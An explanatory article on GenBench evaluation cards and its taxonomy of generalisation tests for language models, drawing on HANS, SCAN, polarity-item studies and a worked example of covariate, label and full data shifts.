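# Evaluation cards for generalisation tests of language models

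## Why does one test score not show how well a language model generalises?

A generalisation test evaluates a language model on data that differs, in a stated way, from the data the model learned from. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write, answer questions or classify text. Researchers run generalisation tests because a model can score high on an ordinary test by relying on patterns that don't hold elsewhere. These tests take many forms, and for years authors described them in their own terms. In 2022 the GenBench project, a group of researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds software for human language), proposed a shared set of categories called the GenBench taxonomy. The project also introduced the GenBench card, a one-table summary on which authors mark what each of their experiments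 tests.

### Training data, test data and the random split

A language model generalises when it uses what it learned from past cases, its training data, to perform well on new ones. The new cases are the test data, which the developers hold back until training is over. A benchmark is a test that many groups run with the same data and scoring rule so that they can compare their models' results.

Test data usually comes from a random split. Suppose a team has 100,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. The team shuffles them, trains a model on 90,000 and tests it on the other 10,000. Because the split is random, both sets contain much the same mix of films, slang and reviewers' habits. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, so this kind of test is called an i.i.d. test. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source, such as restaurant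 reviews or film reviews from forty years earlier.

Developers build and use current models in stages, so "the data the model learned from" can refer to more than one set of data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. In finetuning, developers train it further on a smaller set, often labelled examples of one task. In prompting, the user writes an instruction, either alone (zero-shot) or followed by a few worked examples (few-shot), and the model itself doesn't change. Test data can resemble what the model saw at one stage and differ from what it saw at another. How a model is prompted also affects its score. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, gave six pretrained models the same benchmark questions with varying numbers of worked examples. On four of the five benchmarks, the models did poorly with no examples and much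 better with one, and the gains levelled off at around ten.

### Why researchers trusted random splits

The random split catches models that have only memorised their training examples, because they would do badly on examples they had never seen. It also takes little effort, and researchers don't have to guess how future cases will differ from past ones. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), the preprint that introduced the GenBench taxonomy, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues write that for decades it was common to require only that training and test data be different.

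Scores on these splits rose steadily. This looked like progress in language understanding, and some of it surely was. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their grammatical structure marked by hand, came out in 1993. Programs that recover that structure scored above 80% on it at the end of the 1990s, close to 90% in the following decade, and up to 96% by 2020.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks into one benchmark, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. The public leaderboard ranked systems by their average score over the nine tasks. A plain neural network trained separately on each task averaged 63.9, and the paper's best system reached 70.0. Wang and colleagues concluded that the methods of the day could not solve GLUE. Hupkes and colleagues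 report that scores passed 90 in less than a year, and that by 2019 models had matched or beaten human scores on a wide range of tasks.

Besides the average score, Wang and colleagues provided a diagnostic set of 1,100 examples that isolate particular difficulties, such as double negation. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their best system scored 28, while six NLP researchers who answered a sample averaged 80. But Wang and colleagues offered the set as a tool for analysis, and it did not count towards the leaderboard.

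### The HANS test

The best-known case of a misleadingly good score comes from MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), one of GLUE's nine tasks and the standard dataset for natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, each labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral, with premises from sources such as fiction, government reports and transcribed speech.

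In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were getting MNLI right by a shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The shortcut often works. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" does entail "The banker saw the actor". But it fails on "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", which share every word although neither entails the other. McCoy and colleagues also defined two narrower versions. Under the subsequence version, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". Under the constituent version, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept".

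MNLI's training data favours the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly with a second crude rule about the word "not" and still use the shortcut for other pairs.

The ordinary test could not expose the problem because so few pairs contradict the shortcut. By the same counts, they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the training pairs. I.i.d. test data should have the same mix, so 10,000 test pairs would include about seven of them. A model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

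So McCoy and colleagues built a test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which those rare pairs are common. For each of the three versions of the shortcut, they wrote ten sentence templates, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that go together plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in the relevant grammatical patterns. The words and constructions were therefore mostly familiar, but overlap went together with entailment less often than in MNLI. Because contradiction and neutral were hard to tell apart in these sentences, HANS merges them into one label, non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%.

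They then trained four models on MNLI and ran them on HANS. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained model that was the state of the art at the time, which they finetuned on MNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Its HANS results were these:

| Version of the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
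| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

On pairs that only swap subject and object, like the judge and the lawyer above, BERT scored 0%. The six groups are equal in size, so its overall accuracy is about 55%. The breakdown by group shows that BERT almost always answered "entailment", but the overall score alone looks like guessing. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reproduced the result. Averaged over ten runs, BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and it answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the HANS pairs.

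McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to people to check whether it is simply hard. Three linguists averaged 97%, and 95 crowd workers averaged 76%. An earlier study had found that crowd workers averaged 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so their mistakes do not seem to come from the shortcut.

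McCoy and colleagues also tested whether BERT's failures came from its design or its training data. They retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, none of which appeared in HANS. The retrained BERT scored 100% in every HANS group, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions of BERT differ by only 0.3 points on MNLI but by at least 84 points in the HANS groups where the shortcut fails, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that one score is not enough.

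The retrained model could have memorised the templates, so it is less clear how much it really learned. The researchers left some templates out of the extra training data and tested BERT on those, with mixed results. BERT did well on unseen sentences of the type "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail that the artists saw them. But it scored 0% on unseen pairs where a passive sentence entails its active counterpart, probably because the training data still contained many passives with the opposite label.

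Newer models have long since replaced BERT. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI when Min and colleagues prompted it without examples. Smaller models still showed BERT's pattern when finetuned in the same way. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both also from 2024, scored 92 to 93% on MNLI after training on a small part of it, but 39% and 45% on the HANS pairs whose right answer is non-entailment.

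A rise in HANS accuracy alone can also be mistaken for better generalisation. When Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning alongside the sentence itself, its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences and pushed the model towards "non-entailment", which raises accuracy on HANS but lowers it elsewhere.

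### One word, many meanings

HANS was one of many studies that found failures in models with good test scores. Hupkes and colleagues list many others in their review. Some models did worse when the genre or topic of the text changed, or when the text came from a different group of speakers. Others failed on longer sentences than they had trained on, on new combinations of familiar words, or on a familiar task in a slightly different format. All these studies used the word "generalisation". In the five years before the review, more than 1,200 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, used the term in their title or abstract.

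For Hupkes and colleagues, the problem was that these papers meant different things by generalisation. MNLI shows how much the meanings can differ. Its second test section contains genres absent from the training data, so it is also an out-of-distribution test. The finetuned Llama model scored 93% on this section, slightly better than on the familiar genres, but 39% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. One paper could report that the model generalises and another that it does not, and both would be right. Without a common way to state which difference between training and test data each paper had examined, readers could not easily tell that the two results were compatible, and researchers could not see which kinds of generalisation the field had tested thoroughly and which it had neglected.

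GenBench set out to supply that common description. Its taxonomy has twenty authors from universities and companies in several countries, and the first is Dieuwke Hupkes, a researcher at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. *A taxonomy and review of generalisation research in NLP* appeared as a preprint in October 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in October 2023. On its website, GenBench says it aims to make up-to-date generalisation tests normal practice, since researchers who propose new models usually do not run such tests systematically. Besides the taxonomy and a large review of earlier experiments, the group built an online tool for producing the cards and announced workshops for December 2023 in Singapore and November 2024 in Miami.

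The taxonomy describes each experiment along five axes, and the card shows its place on each in one table. Hupkes and colleagues made the axes nominal, meaning that the categories have no order. A card therefore records what kind of test the researchers ran, but not whether the test was good or whether the model passed.

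## What kinds of generalisation do tests probe, and why do researchers test them?

Two of the five axes in the GenBench taxonomy describe what a test is for. The motivation axis records why researchers ran the test, and the type axis records which kind of generalisation they wanted to test, such as coping with a new language or with new combinations of familiar words.

### Four motivations

A test has a practical motivation when researchers want to know where they can use a model, or which changes would make it work better there. For example, they might ask whether a translation system trained on carefully edited text works well on noisy internet forum posts.

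Some researchers with a cognitive motivation measure models against people, because people learn from little data and easily recombine what they know. Others use models to learn about people. For example, linguists have long argued that children hear too little evidence to work out certain rules of grammar, and so must be born with some knowledge of syntax. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained language models on roughly as many words as a young child hears, to see whether the models could learn the rules without that inborn knowledge.

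When the motivation is intrinsic, researchers test whether a model has learned the task they meant it to learn. HANS, the test that exposed BERT's word-overlap shortcut, is an example. Researchers disagree about what would show that a model has learned a task. Some require it to handle new combinations of familiar parts, while others want it to succeed on other datasets for the same task or on many different tasks.

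The last motivation is fairness and inclusivity. Researchers ask whether a model works as well for minority groups as for everyone else, or whether it repeats biases in its training data. Hupkes and colleagues also include some work on efficiency in this category. A model that learns from less data can serve languages in which little text exists, and smaller laboratories can use a model that needs less computing power.

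The same experiment can serve several of these motives, so Hupkes and colleagues classify each study by the reasons its authors give. The motive matters because it changes what a failure means. For example, Lake and Baroni (2017) had a cognitive motive for the tests in *Generalization without Systematicity*, which introduced the SCAN dataset. SCAN consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. In one experiment, they trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the rest, which need 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. A person who can walk around and can jump can also do one after the other, however long that takes, so Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks had not extracted the rules.

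Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested newer models on the same question, but mainly to learn which training method works best. Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.9% on SCAN's long commands after ordinary finetuning and 23.4% after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones. Fu and Liu treat the lower score as a baseline and nearly doubling it as a success, but 23.4% is about as bad as the 20.8% reported in 2017 if the question is whether the model follows rules as a person does.

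### Compositional generalisation

Hupkes and colleagues define compositional generalisation as a model's ability to systematically recombine familiar elements, so that it maps new inputs built from them to the right outputs. In language, the input is usually a phrase or sentence and the output is its meaning.

Lake and Baroni's "jump" experiment tests whether networks can use a verb they have seen only on its own in the kinds of combinations they have seen with other verbs. During training, the networks saw "jump" only as a command by itself, which made up about a tenth of what they saw. They saw the other verbs both alone and in every kind of combination, such as "run twice" or "walk opposite left and run twice". The test contained all the combined commands with "jump". Anyone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice".

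Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, running each five times. The best design scored 1.2%. But when they split the commands at random, the best design scored 99.8%, so the networks could learn the SCAN commands.

The best network scored much higher, 90.3%, when "turn left" took the place of "jump". This is probably because the action for turning left also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the networks had seen the jumping action only by itself. Adding some combined "jump" commands to the training data helped, but slowly. The best network reached 38.3% after seeing eight of them and 88.4% after 32, while a learner that knew the rule for "twice" wouldn't have needed any.

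Even the networks that succeeded on the "turn left" test made mistakes that are hard to explain if they had learned a rule. One correctly interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" but misinterpreted "jump right and turn left".

Those networks were trained from scratch, whereas Fu and Liu finetuned models that had already learned from huge amounts of text. Pretraining did not solve the problem of length. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 12% and 23% on SCAN's long commands, depending on the training method. They did much better on the "turn left" test, at 69% to 79%, though no better than the best small network of 2017. Both are small models from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of how the largest models of 2026 would do.

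Stronger models also have trouble with length. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write that language models can do some tasks better than people but remain unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On its own, the model often did well on the short versions and poorly on the long ones.

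The model did much better inside a harness, which is software that controls what the model sees and can do. The harness that worked best keeps the long text outside the model. The model writes code that cuts up the text and passes small pieces to further language model calls. Each call gets a short problem of a kind the model can already solve, so the system generalised to longer tasks without any single call having to handle a longer task.

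Another approach is to train a network to combine things. Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that networks might learn to look for rules if they practised on many small rule systems, and they later trained a network this way. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that network in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. In each exercise, the network gets 14 worked examples from a small invented language and must interpret new phrases in it. It got 95.2% of the standard test phrases right. But as the phrases grew from two symbols to eight, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%, even though all of these lengths had occurred in training. At nine symbols it was 16.3%. Most of the practice phrases had only two to four symbols, and the standard test phrases had much the same structure, so the 95.2% reflects the network's performance on easy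 cases.

A more basic objection to running such tests on pretrained models is that the models may already have seen the held-out combinations. SCAN's "jump" training set leaves out "jump twice", but a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen the phrase. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. To avoid it, they showed 11 models from 2024 and 2025 all 16 examples of a puzzle in which each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a grid. The models had to write a program that reproduces the grids. A program scored 100 if it handled each letter separately and 0 if it did no better than a list of all the cases.

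OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter determined one row of the grid, but only 0.7 when each letter determined four scattered cells. The best of the 11 models on the scattered version, Google's Gemini 2.5, averaged 10. The two puzzles are equally compositional, so the models seem to have relied on the familiar layout of the first.

Researchers can also make leakage less likely by using nonsense words. In *DecompSR* (2025), a test of multi-step spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini scored lower on both short and long problems when nonsense words replaced the English ones.

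### Structural generalisation

Structural generalisation is a model's ability to process or produce grammatically correct forms it hasn't seen before, whether or not it can interpret them. SCAN tests compositional generalisation because the model has to output actions, which represent the command's meaning. A structural test needs only sentences, so it is easier to run on a plain language model, which takes in and produces text. Hupkes and colleagues consider it an open question how to test such a model for compositional generalisation, since form and meaning share one vocabulary in that setting.

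Some structural tests cover word forms. Psychologists test children with invented nouns, such as "wug", to see whether they will say "wugs" for more than one, and researchers have adapted the idea for models. Other structural tests cover sentence structure. Researchers often remove a construction from the training text and check whether the model masters it anyway.

In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) examined how language models handle words such as "any" and "ever". Linguists call these negative polarity items because they are acceptable only in certain surroundings, typically negative ones. "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is fine, but "Mary ate any cookies" isn't. These words can also appear in questions, in conditions with "if", and after words such as "rarely" or "only". Jumelet and colleagues studied nine such environments.

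They started with English Wikipedia articles containing over 90 million words and symbols. For each environment, they made a copy without the sentences in which that environment licenses a polarity item. For adverbs, for example, they removed sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept those like "Mary rarely ate cookies". They trained three new models on each copy, then checked whether the models gave "ever" a higher probability after "A lady rarely" than after "A lady sometimes". Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

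| Environment | Accuracy with the full text | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative determiner ("no teacher") | 93% | 89% |
| Adverb ("rarely") | 88% | 81% |
| "Only" | 84% | 74% |
| Sentence negation ("not") | 82% | 69% |
| Condition ("if") | 80% | 65% |

In the other four environments, accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points. The models therefore relied partly on having seen particular words together, but they also generalised to some extent from the eight remaining environments.

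Hupkes and colleagues class the experiment as structural because the models only had to prefer one form over another, although Jumelet and colleagues describe what it tests as knowledge of meaning. The category depends on what a model has to produce and reveals little about the knowledge it draws on. The nine environments do share a property of meaning, because they all allow inferences from the general to the specific. For example, if Mary didn't write a paper, she didn't write a linguistics paper either. Jumelet and colleagues leave for later work whether the models also learned which inferences the environments allow.

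Other researchers use "structural" differently, which can mislead readers who know the GenBench terms. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) use it for one kind of compositional generalisation. They work with COGS, a dataset in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. In one part of COGS, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. They call this lexical generalisation. In another part, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but also as subjects in the test. They call this structural generalisation. The GenBench taxonomy classes both as compositional, because the model has to output a meaning.

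Earlier studies had found the second kind much harder, and many researchers attributed this to the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Moisio and colleagues attribute it to the training data, which contained many different words but few different kinds of phrase. When they varied this diversity, greater diversity was associated with better generalisation, equally strongly for words and phrases.

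Researchers still run removal experiments mostly on small models, because they have to train a new model for everything they remove. They also need to know what is in the training text, which is often impossible for the largest models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used models with about 67 million parameters to find out what a model learns from when it has few or no direct examples. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each phenomenon, they estimated every training sentence's contribution, excluded the sentences containing the phenomenon, and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

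They removed those sentences and trained the model again. For all 15 phenomena, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The sentences that mattered tended to share part of the phenomenon's grammatical structure, while shared vocabulary mattered less. So models of this kind do generalise structurally, from related constructions.

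Language models don't learn syntax from examples as efficiently as people. Yang and colleagues tested models on four phenomena that linguists have cited as too rare in children's experience to learn from examples, such as turning a statement with two auxiliary verbs into a question. Models that had seen only 10 million words did better than chance, which counts against the claim that only inborn syntax could explain how children learn these phenomena. But as the amount of text grew, the models improved more slowly than children do. Building in some assumptions from theories of human learning made the models better at grammar overall, but did not reliably help with these four phenomena.

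### Generalisation across tasks

Cross-task generalisation is the ability of a single model to handle different language-processing problems. The way researchers test it has changed along with the models. They used to train one model on several tasks at once to see whether training on one task improved performance on the others, which was the original purpose of GLUE. Then they began to pretrain a model on general text and finetune it for each task separately. Now they often just describe the task in a prompt.

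Hupkes and colleagues classify an experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022) as a test of generalisation across tasks. Wei and colleagues rewrote existing datasets as instructions and grouped them by kind of task, such as translation or natural language inference. They finetuned a large pretrained model on all but one group, then tested it on the group they had left out. This training generally improved the model's answers on the held-out tasks.

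However, the held-out group is new only relative to the finetuning data. Nobody controlled the pretraining text, which may well contain examples of the same task. Hupkes and colleagues point out that researchers can at least compare scores with and without finetuning, which shows how much the model gained from training on the other tasks and how much it could do already. They found that few studies of this type make the comparison.

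Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021), in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, avoided the difficulty by controlling all of the training text, but they used a rather unusual idea of a task, treating each of the nine environments for "any" and "ever" as a separate one. They trained some models on the full Wikipedia text and others on versions in which polarity items occurred in only one of the nine environments, replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones of the same length. In seven of the nine environments, the models trained on the full text learned faster and ended up more accurate. The other environments helped more when an environment was rarer.

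Weber and colleagues used the same Wikipedia text, test sentences and network design as Jumelet and colleagues, and two people worked on both studies. Jumelet and colleagues tested whether a model extends a grammatical pattern to a new environment, and Weber and colleagues tested whether learning one task helps with another, but the two experiments are nearly the same. Hupkes and colleagues mention Weber and colleagues' study under both kinds of generalisation and remark that the word "task" can be interpreted loosely. Someone filling in a GenBench card for that study could justify choosing either kind.

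On ordinary tasks, the largest models make much generalisation look easy. Moisio and colleagues begin by observing that such models are increasingly good at tasks and languages outside their training data. Fu and Liu review several recent studies in which reinforcement learning on one kind of problem improved results on another. In one, training on geometry improved results on algebra. In another, a Llama model trained only on records of how software changes over time did well on other software engineering tasks.

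### Generalisation across languages

Most of the recent progress in language processing depends on amounts of text that exist only for English and a few other languages. Cross-lingual tests measure whether what a model learns in one language carries over to others. Hupkes and colleagues note that human ability is a poor target here, because people don't generalise well across languages either.

Hupkes and colleagues describe a test that Pires and colleagues (2019) ran on Multilingual BERT. Pires and colleagues finetuned the model on labelled examples in English only, then gave it the same task in other languages. The model had been pretrained on text in those languages, but had never been given examples of the task in them. It did well even in languages with a different script, so it wasn't relying only on shared words. But it had systematic trouble with languages whose word order differs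 from English, such as Japanese.

A second way to test cross-lingual generalisation is to compare a model trained on many languages with one trained on a single language. If the multilingual model is better at that language, something it learned from the other languages has carried over. Hupkes and colleagues found many papers on multilingual models but relatively few designed to test this.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) extends the test for polarity items beyond English. It has over 12,000 pairs of sentences in 33 languages, and in each pair only one sentence uses a polarity item correctly. The 12 multilingual models tested struggled most in languages with little text to learn from. They also struggled with pairs that a simple count of neighbouring words cannot solve. A test like this probes both structural and cross-lingual generalisation. If a model does poorly in a language,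 it doesn't show whether the model failed to carry a pattern over from languages with more text or never learned the language well.

### Generalisation across domains

Domain generalisation is the type that comes up most often in practical use and the hardest to define. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that "domain" has no precise definition. Broadly, it means a collection of texts with its own subject matter or style, such as letters, telephone calls, government documents or biomedical papers. A typical test takes a model that has learned to judge reviews of existing products and gives it reviews of a newly released one.

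Domains can also differ by time. Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text written up to a certain date and tested how well they predicted text written later. The models did worse on the later text than on text from the training period, and the gap widened the later the text was written. This matters to anyone who uses a language model, because people always use a model after its training data ends.

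The finetuned Llama model's results on MNLI suggest that a change of genre alone may lower a modern model's performance very little. Zhang and colleagues found larger losses on long, demanding tasks. In one experiment, they trained a model on 300 documents about stances on Twitter and tested it on 300 about errors in language model transcripts. Without a harness, the model improved steadily on the training documents, but little of this improvement carried over to the test documents. With the harness that splits up the work, results on both sets rose together. Zhang and colleagues call this a change of domain, but finding an error in a transcript could equally count as a different task.

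Dialects are harder to classify. Blodgett and colleagues (2016) studied how well language tools trained on text from one population work for another, using African-American English as the example. Hupkes and colleagues count this under domains, but they could have counted it under languages, because linguists have no agreed measure that separates a dialect from a language. Hindi and Urdu are similar in everyday speech but count as two languages, partly because of their scripts and history. A test from Hindi to Urdu would therefore be cross-lingual, while a test between two varieties of English that differ in grammar and vocabulary would be a test across domains.

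Whether a dialect is classed as a domain or a language also affects how people respond to a failure. A team that treats it as a domain will probably try to adapt its existing model with some text in that dialect, while a team that treats it as a language may ask for separate data collection and benchmarks. The motivation axis helps a little, since the motive for such a study will usually be fairness under either classification.

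### Robustness

Robustness generalisation is the ability to learn a solution that doesn't depend on accidental patterns in the training data. These patterns often come from how people made the dataset. For the standard natural language inference datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote hypotheses that it entails, contradicts or leaves open. When people write a contradiction, they tend to use words such as "not" or "nobody".

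Gururangan and colleagues (2018) showed how well these habits predict the labels. They trained a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and tested it on other hypotheses from the same collections, again without the premises. A hypothesis alone doesn't show whether it follows from its premise, so a classifier that had learned the real task would have had to guess. Theirs did much better than guessing because it had learned patterns in wording and grammar, such as the link between negation and the label "contradiction".

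This experiment checks the data rather than testing generalisation as the others do. The training and test hypotheses come from the same source, and only the premises are withheld. The result explains why other researchers later found that models with high scores on one inference dataset do poorly on another.

Hupkes and colleagues describe two more situations of this kind. In the first, researchers keep using the same fixed split of a dataset for years. Gorman and Bedrick (2019) found that models did much worse on new random splits than on the standard split behind their reported scores. In the second, a dataset contains too much or too little about some group of people. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found toxicity classifiers that gave "I am a gay man" a high score because "gay" often occurred in toxic comments in the training data. An average score can hide such a failure, so some researchers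 instead report accuracy for the group on which the model does worst.

Current models still learn shortcuts when finetuning data contains them, as the finetuned Llama model did with word overlap. They are also sensitive to wording, and Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 to 2026 in which rewording an input without changing its meaning led to very different outputs.

Robustness is named for a flaw in the training data, whereas the other types of generalisation are named for what the model has to carry over or what it has to carry it to, such as another language, another task or a new combination. Researchers can choose these before they begin, but nobody plans the flaw, and researchers often discover it only after a model has failed. A test can therefore count as a robustness test or as another type depending on how researchers explain the result. For example, BERT's failure on HANS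 pairs that only swap subject and object looks like a failure to combine familiar words into a meaning, and researchers could have presented these pairs as a compositional test. HANS counts as a robustness test because McCoy and colleagues traced the failure to a shortcut that the training data rewards.

The GenBench website defines robustness more widely, as how well a model handles different kinds of input for the same task. That definition would also cover a model that learns to judge film reviews and is then tested on restaurant reviews, although the taxonomy already covers this case under domains. The paper's narrower definition, based on accidental patterns, separates robustness from generalisation across domains, but only if researchers know why their model failed.

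## How is the difference between training data and test data described?

In the GenBench taxonomy, the motivation and type axes record what a test is for, and the other three record how the training and test data differ. Authors mark what changes between the two sets of data (shift type), how the difference came about (shift source), and which stages of model building it lies between (shift locus).

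### The two parts of a distribution

A dataset for a language task consists of pairs of an input x and a correct output y. In a dataset for judging reviews, x is the text of a review and y is "positive" or "negative". The distribution of the data, written p(x, y), gives the probability of each pair. A data shift is a difference between two distributions, such as those of the training reviews and the test reviews.

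Hupkes and colleagues split the probability of a pair into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often the input x occurs, and p(y|x) is how often y is the correct output for x. So p(x) describes which texts occur, and p(y|x) describes the task.

If neither p(x) nor p(y|x) changes, the test is an i.i.d. test. In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes (in statistics, a covariate is an input variable). In a label shift, as GenBench uses the term, only p(y|x) changes. In a full shift, both change.

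### A worked example

Hupkes and colleagues illustrate label shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is negative when said of software but positive when said of mascara. Invented numbers illustrate how each kind of shift can affect a score.

Suppose that software reviews contain only two texts. "It doesn't run" makes up 30% of them and is negative 95% of the time. "Love it" makes up the other 70% and is positive 98% of the time. The best a classifier can do is answer "negative" to every "it doesn't run" and "positive" to every "love it". Its accuracy is then

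0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.971, or 97.1%.

Now keep this classifier as it is and change the reviews:

| What changes | Share of "it doesn't run" | How often "it doesn't run" is negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 95% | 97.1% |
| Only the mix of texts (covariate shift) | 10% | 95% | 97.7% |
| Only the meaning (label shift) | 30% | 5% | 70.1% |
| Both (full shift) | 10% | 5% | 88.7% |

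The covariate shift slightly improves the score, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on "love it", which becomes more common. The label shift lowers the score by 27 points. The full shift lowers it by only 8.4 points, although more has changed, because "it doesn't run", the phrase with the new meaning, has become rare. If that phrase made up 90% of the mascara reviews instead of 10%, the score would be 14.3%, but the shift would still be called a full shift, so the name of a shift doesn't show how hard it is.

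*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates the effect of a new mix of inputs from the effect of new meanings. It first changes the mix while keeping the old meanings, then changes the meanings while keeping the new mix. For the full shift in the table, the new mix adds 0.6 points and the new meaning takes away 9.0, for a net loss of 8.4. The same change of meaning takes away 27 points when "it doesn't run" is common and 9 when it is rare.

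The covariate shift does no harm here only because the classifier already gives the best possible answer to both texts. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that any other classifier can do worse under a covariate shift alone. For example, BERT did far worse on HANS than on MNLI. Hupkes and colleagues class this as a covariate shift because "entails" means the same in both datasets and only the mix of sentence pairs differs. Pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut are rare in MNLI but common in HANS.

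### Removing a contradiction with a tag

Label shift is awkward to test. In the example, the classifier learns from the training data that "it doesn't run" is negative, and is then marked wrong for giving that answer in the test. Hupkes and colleagues say that it is unclear what good generalisation would be in such a case, and that NLP researchers usually treat label shift as an obstacle to remove before testing.

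They describe two ways to remove it. Developers can train the model further on data from the new setting, or they can add a tag naming the setting to each input. Suppose a classifier has to handle software and mascara reviews in equal numbers. Without a tag, "it doesn't run" is negative half the time, so no classifier can get more than 50% of those reviews right, which limits accuracy on all reviews to 83.6%. With a tag, the classifier can distinguish "software: it doesn't run", which is nearly always negative, from "mascara: it doesn't run", which is nearly always positive, so accuracy can return to 97.1%.

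The tag turns the label shift into a covariate shift, because the correct output for each tagged input is the same in training and test, and only the mix of tags can differ. If each tag is equally common in both, no shift remains. A classifier that has only seen software reviews still has to work out what the word "mascara" implies, but the correct labels in the test no longer conflict with those it was trained on.

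Label shift also occurs when the task changes. An insult might be labelled "negative" in a sentiment task and "positive" in a task that detects toxic comments. The set of possible outputs can change too, for example when a model trained to predict the next word has to mark each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. An instruction in a prompt works like a tag, since it tells the model which task to do.

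*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) gave three language models the same texts with different definitions of a concept in the prompt, and asked whether each text fit the concept. For one text, all three models answered yes under the definition from the Global Terrorism Database, a record of terrorist attacks, but no under a version that counts an assassination only if the target dies.

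But the models did not apply the definitions perfectly. The stricter version only adds a requirement, so any text that meets it also meets the original. Of the assassination texts that a model included under the stricter version, it included only 90.4 to 95.5% under the original.

### Other meanings of "label shift"

Elsewhere in machine learning, "label shift" usually means a change in p(y), how often each output occurs, while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each output, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a program that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but one January the program flags 5%. More people have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) still uses the term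 in this sense.

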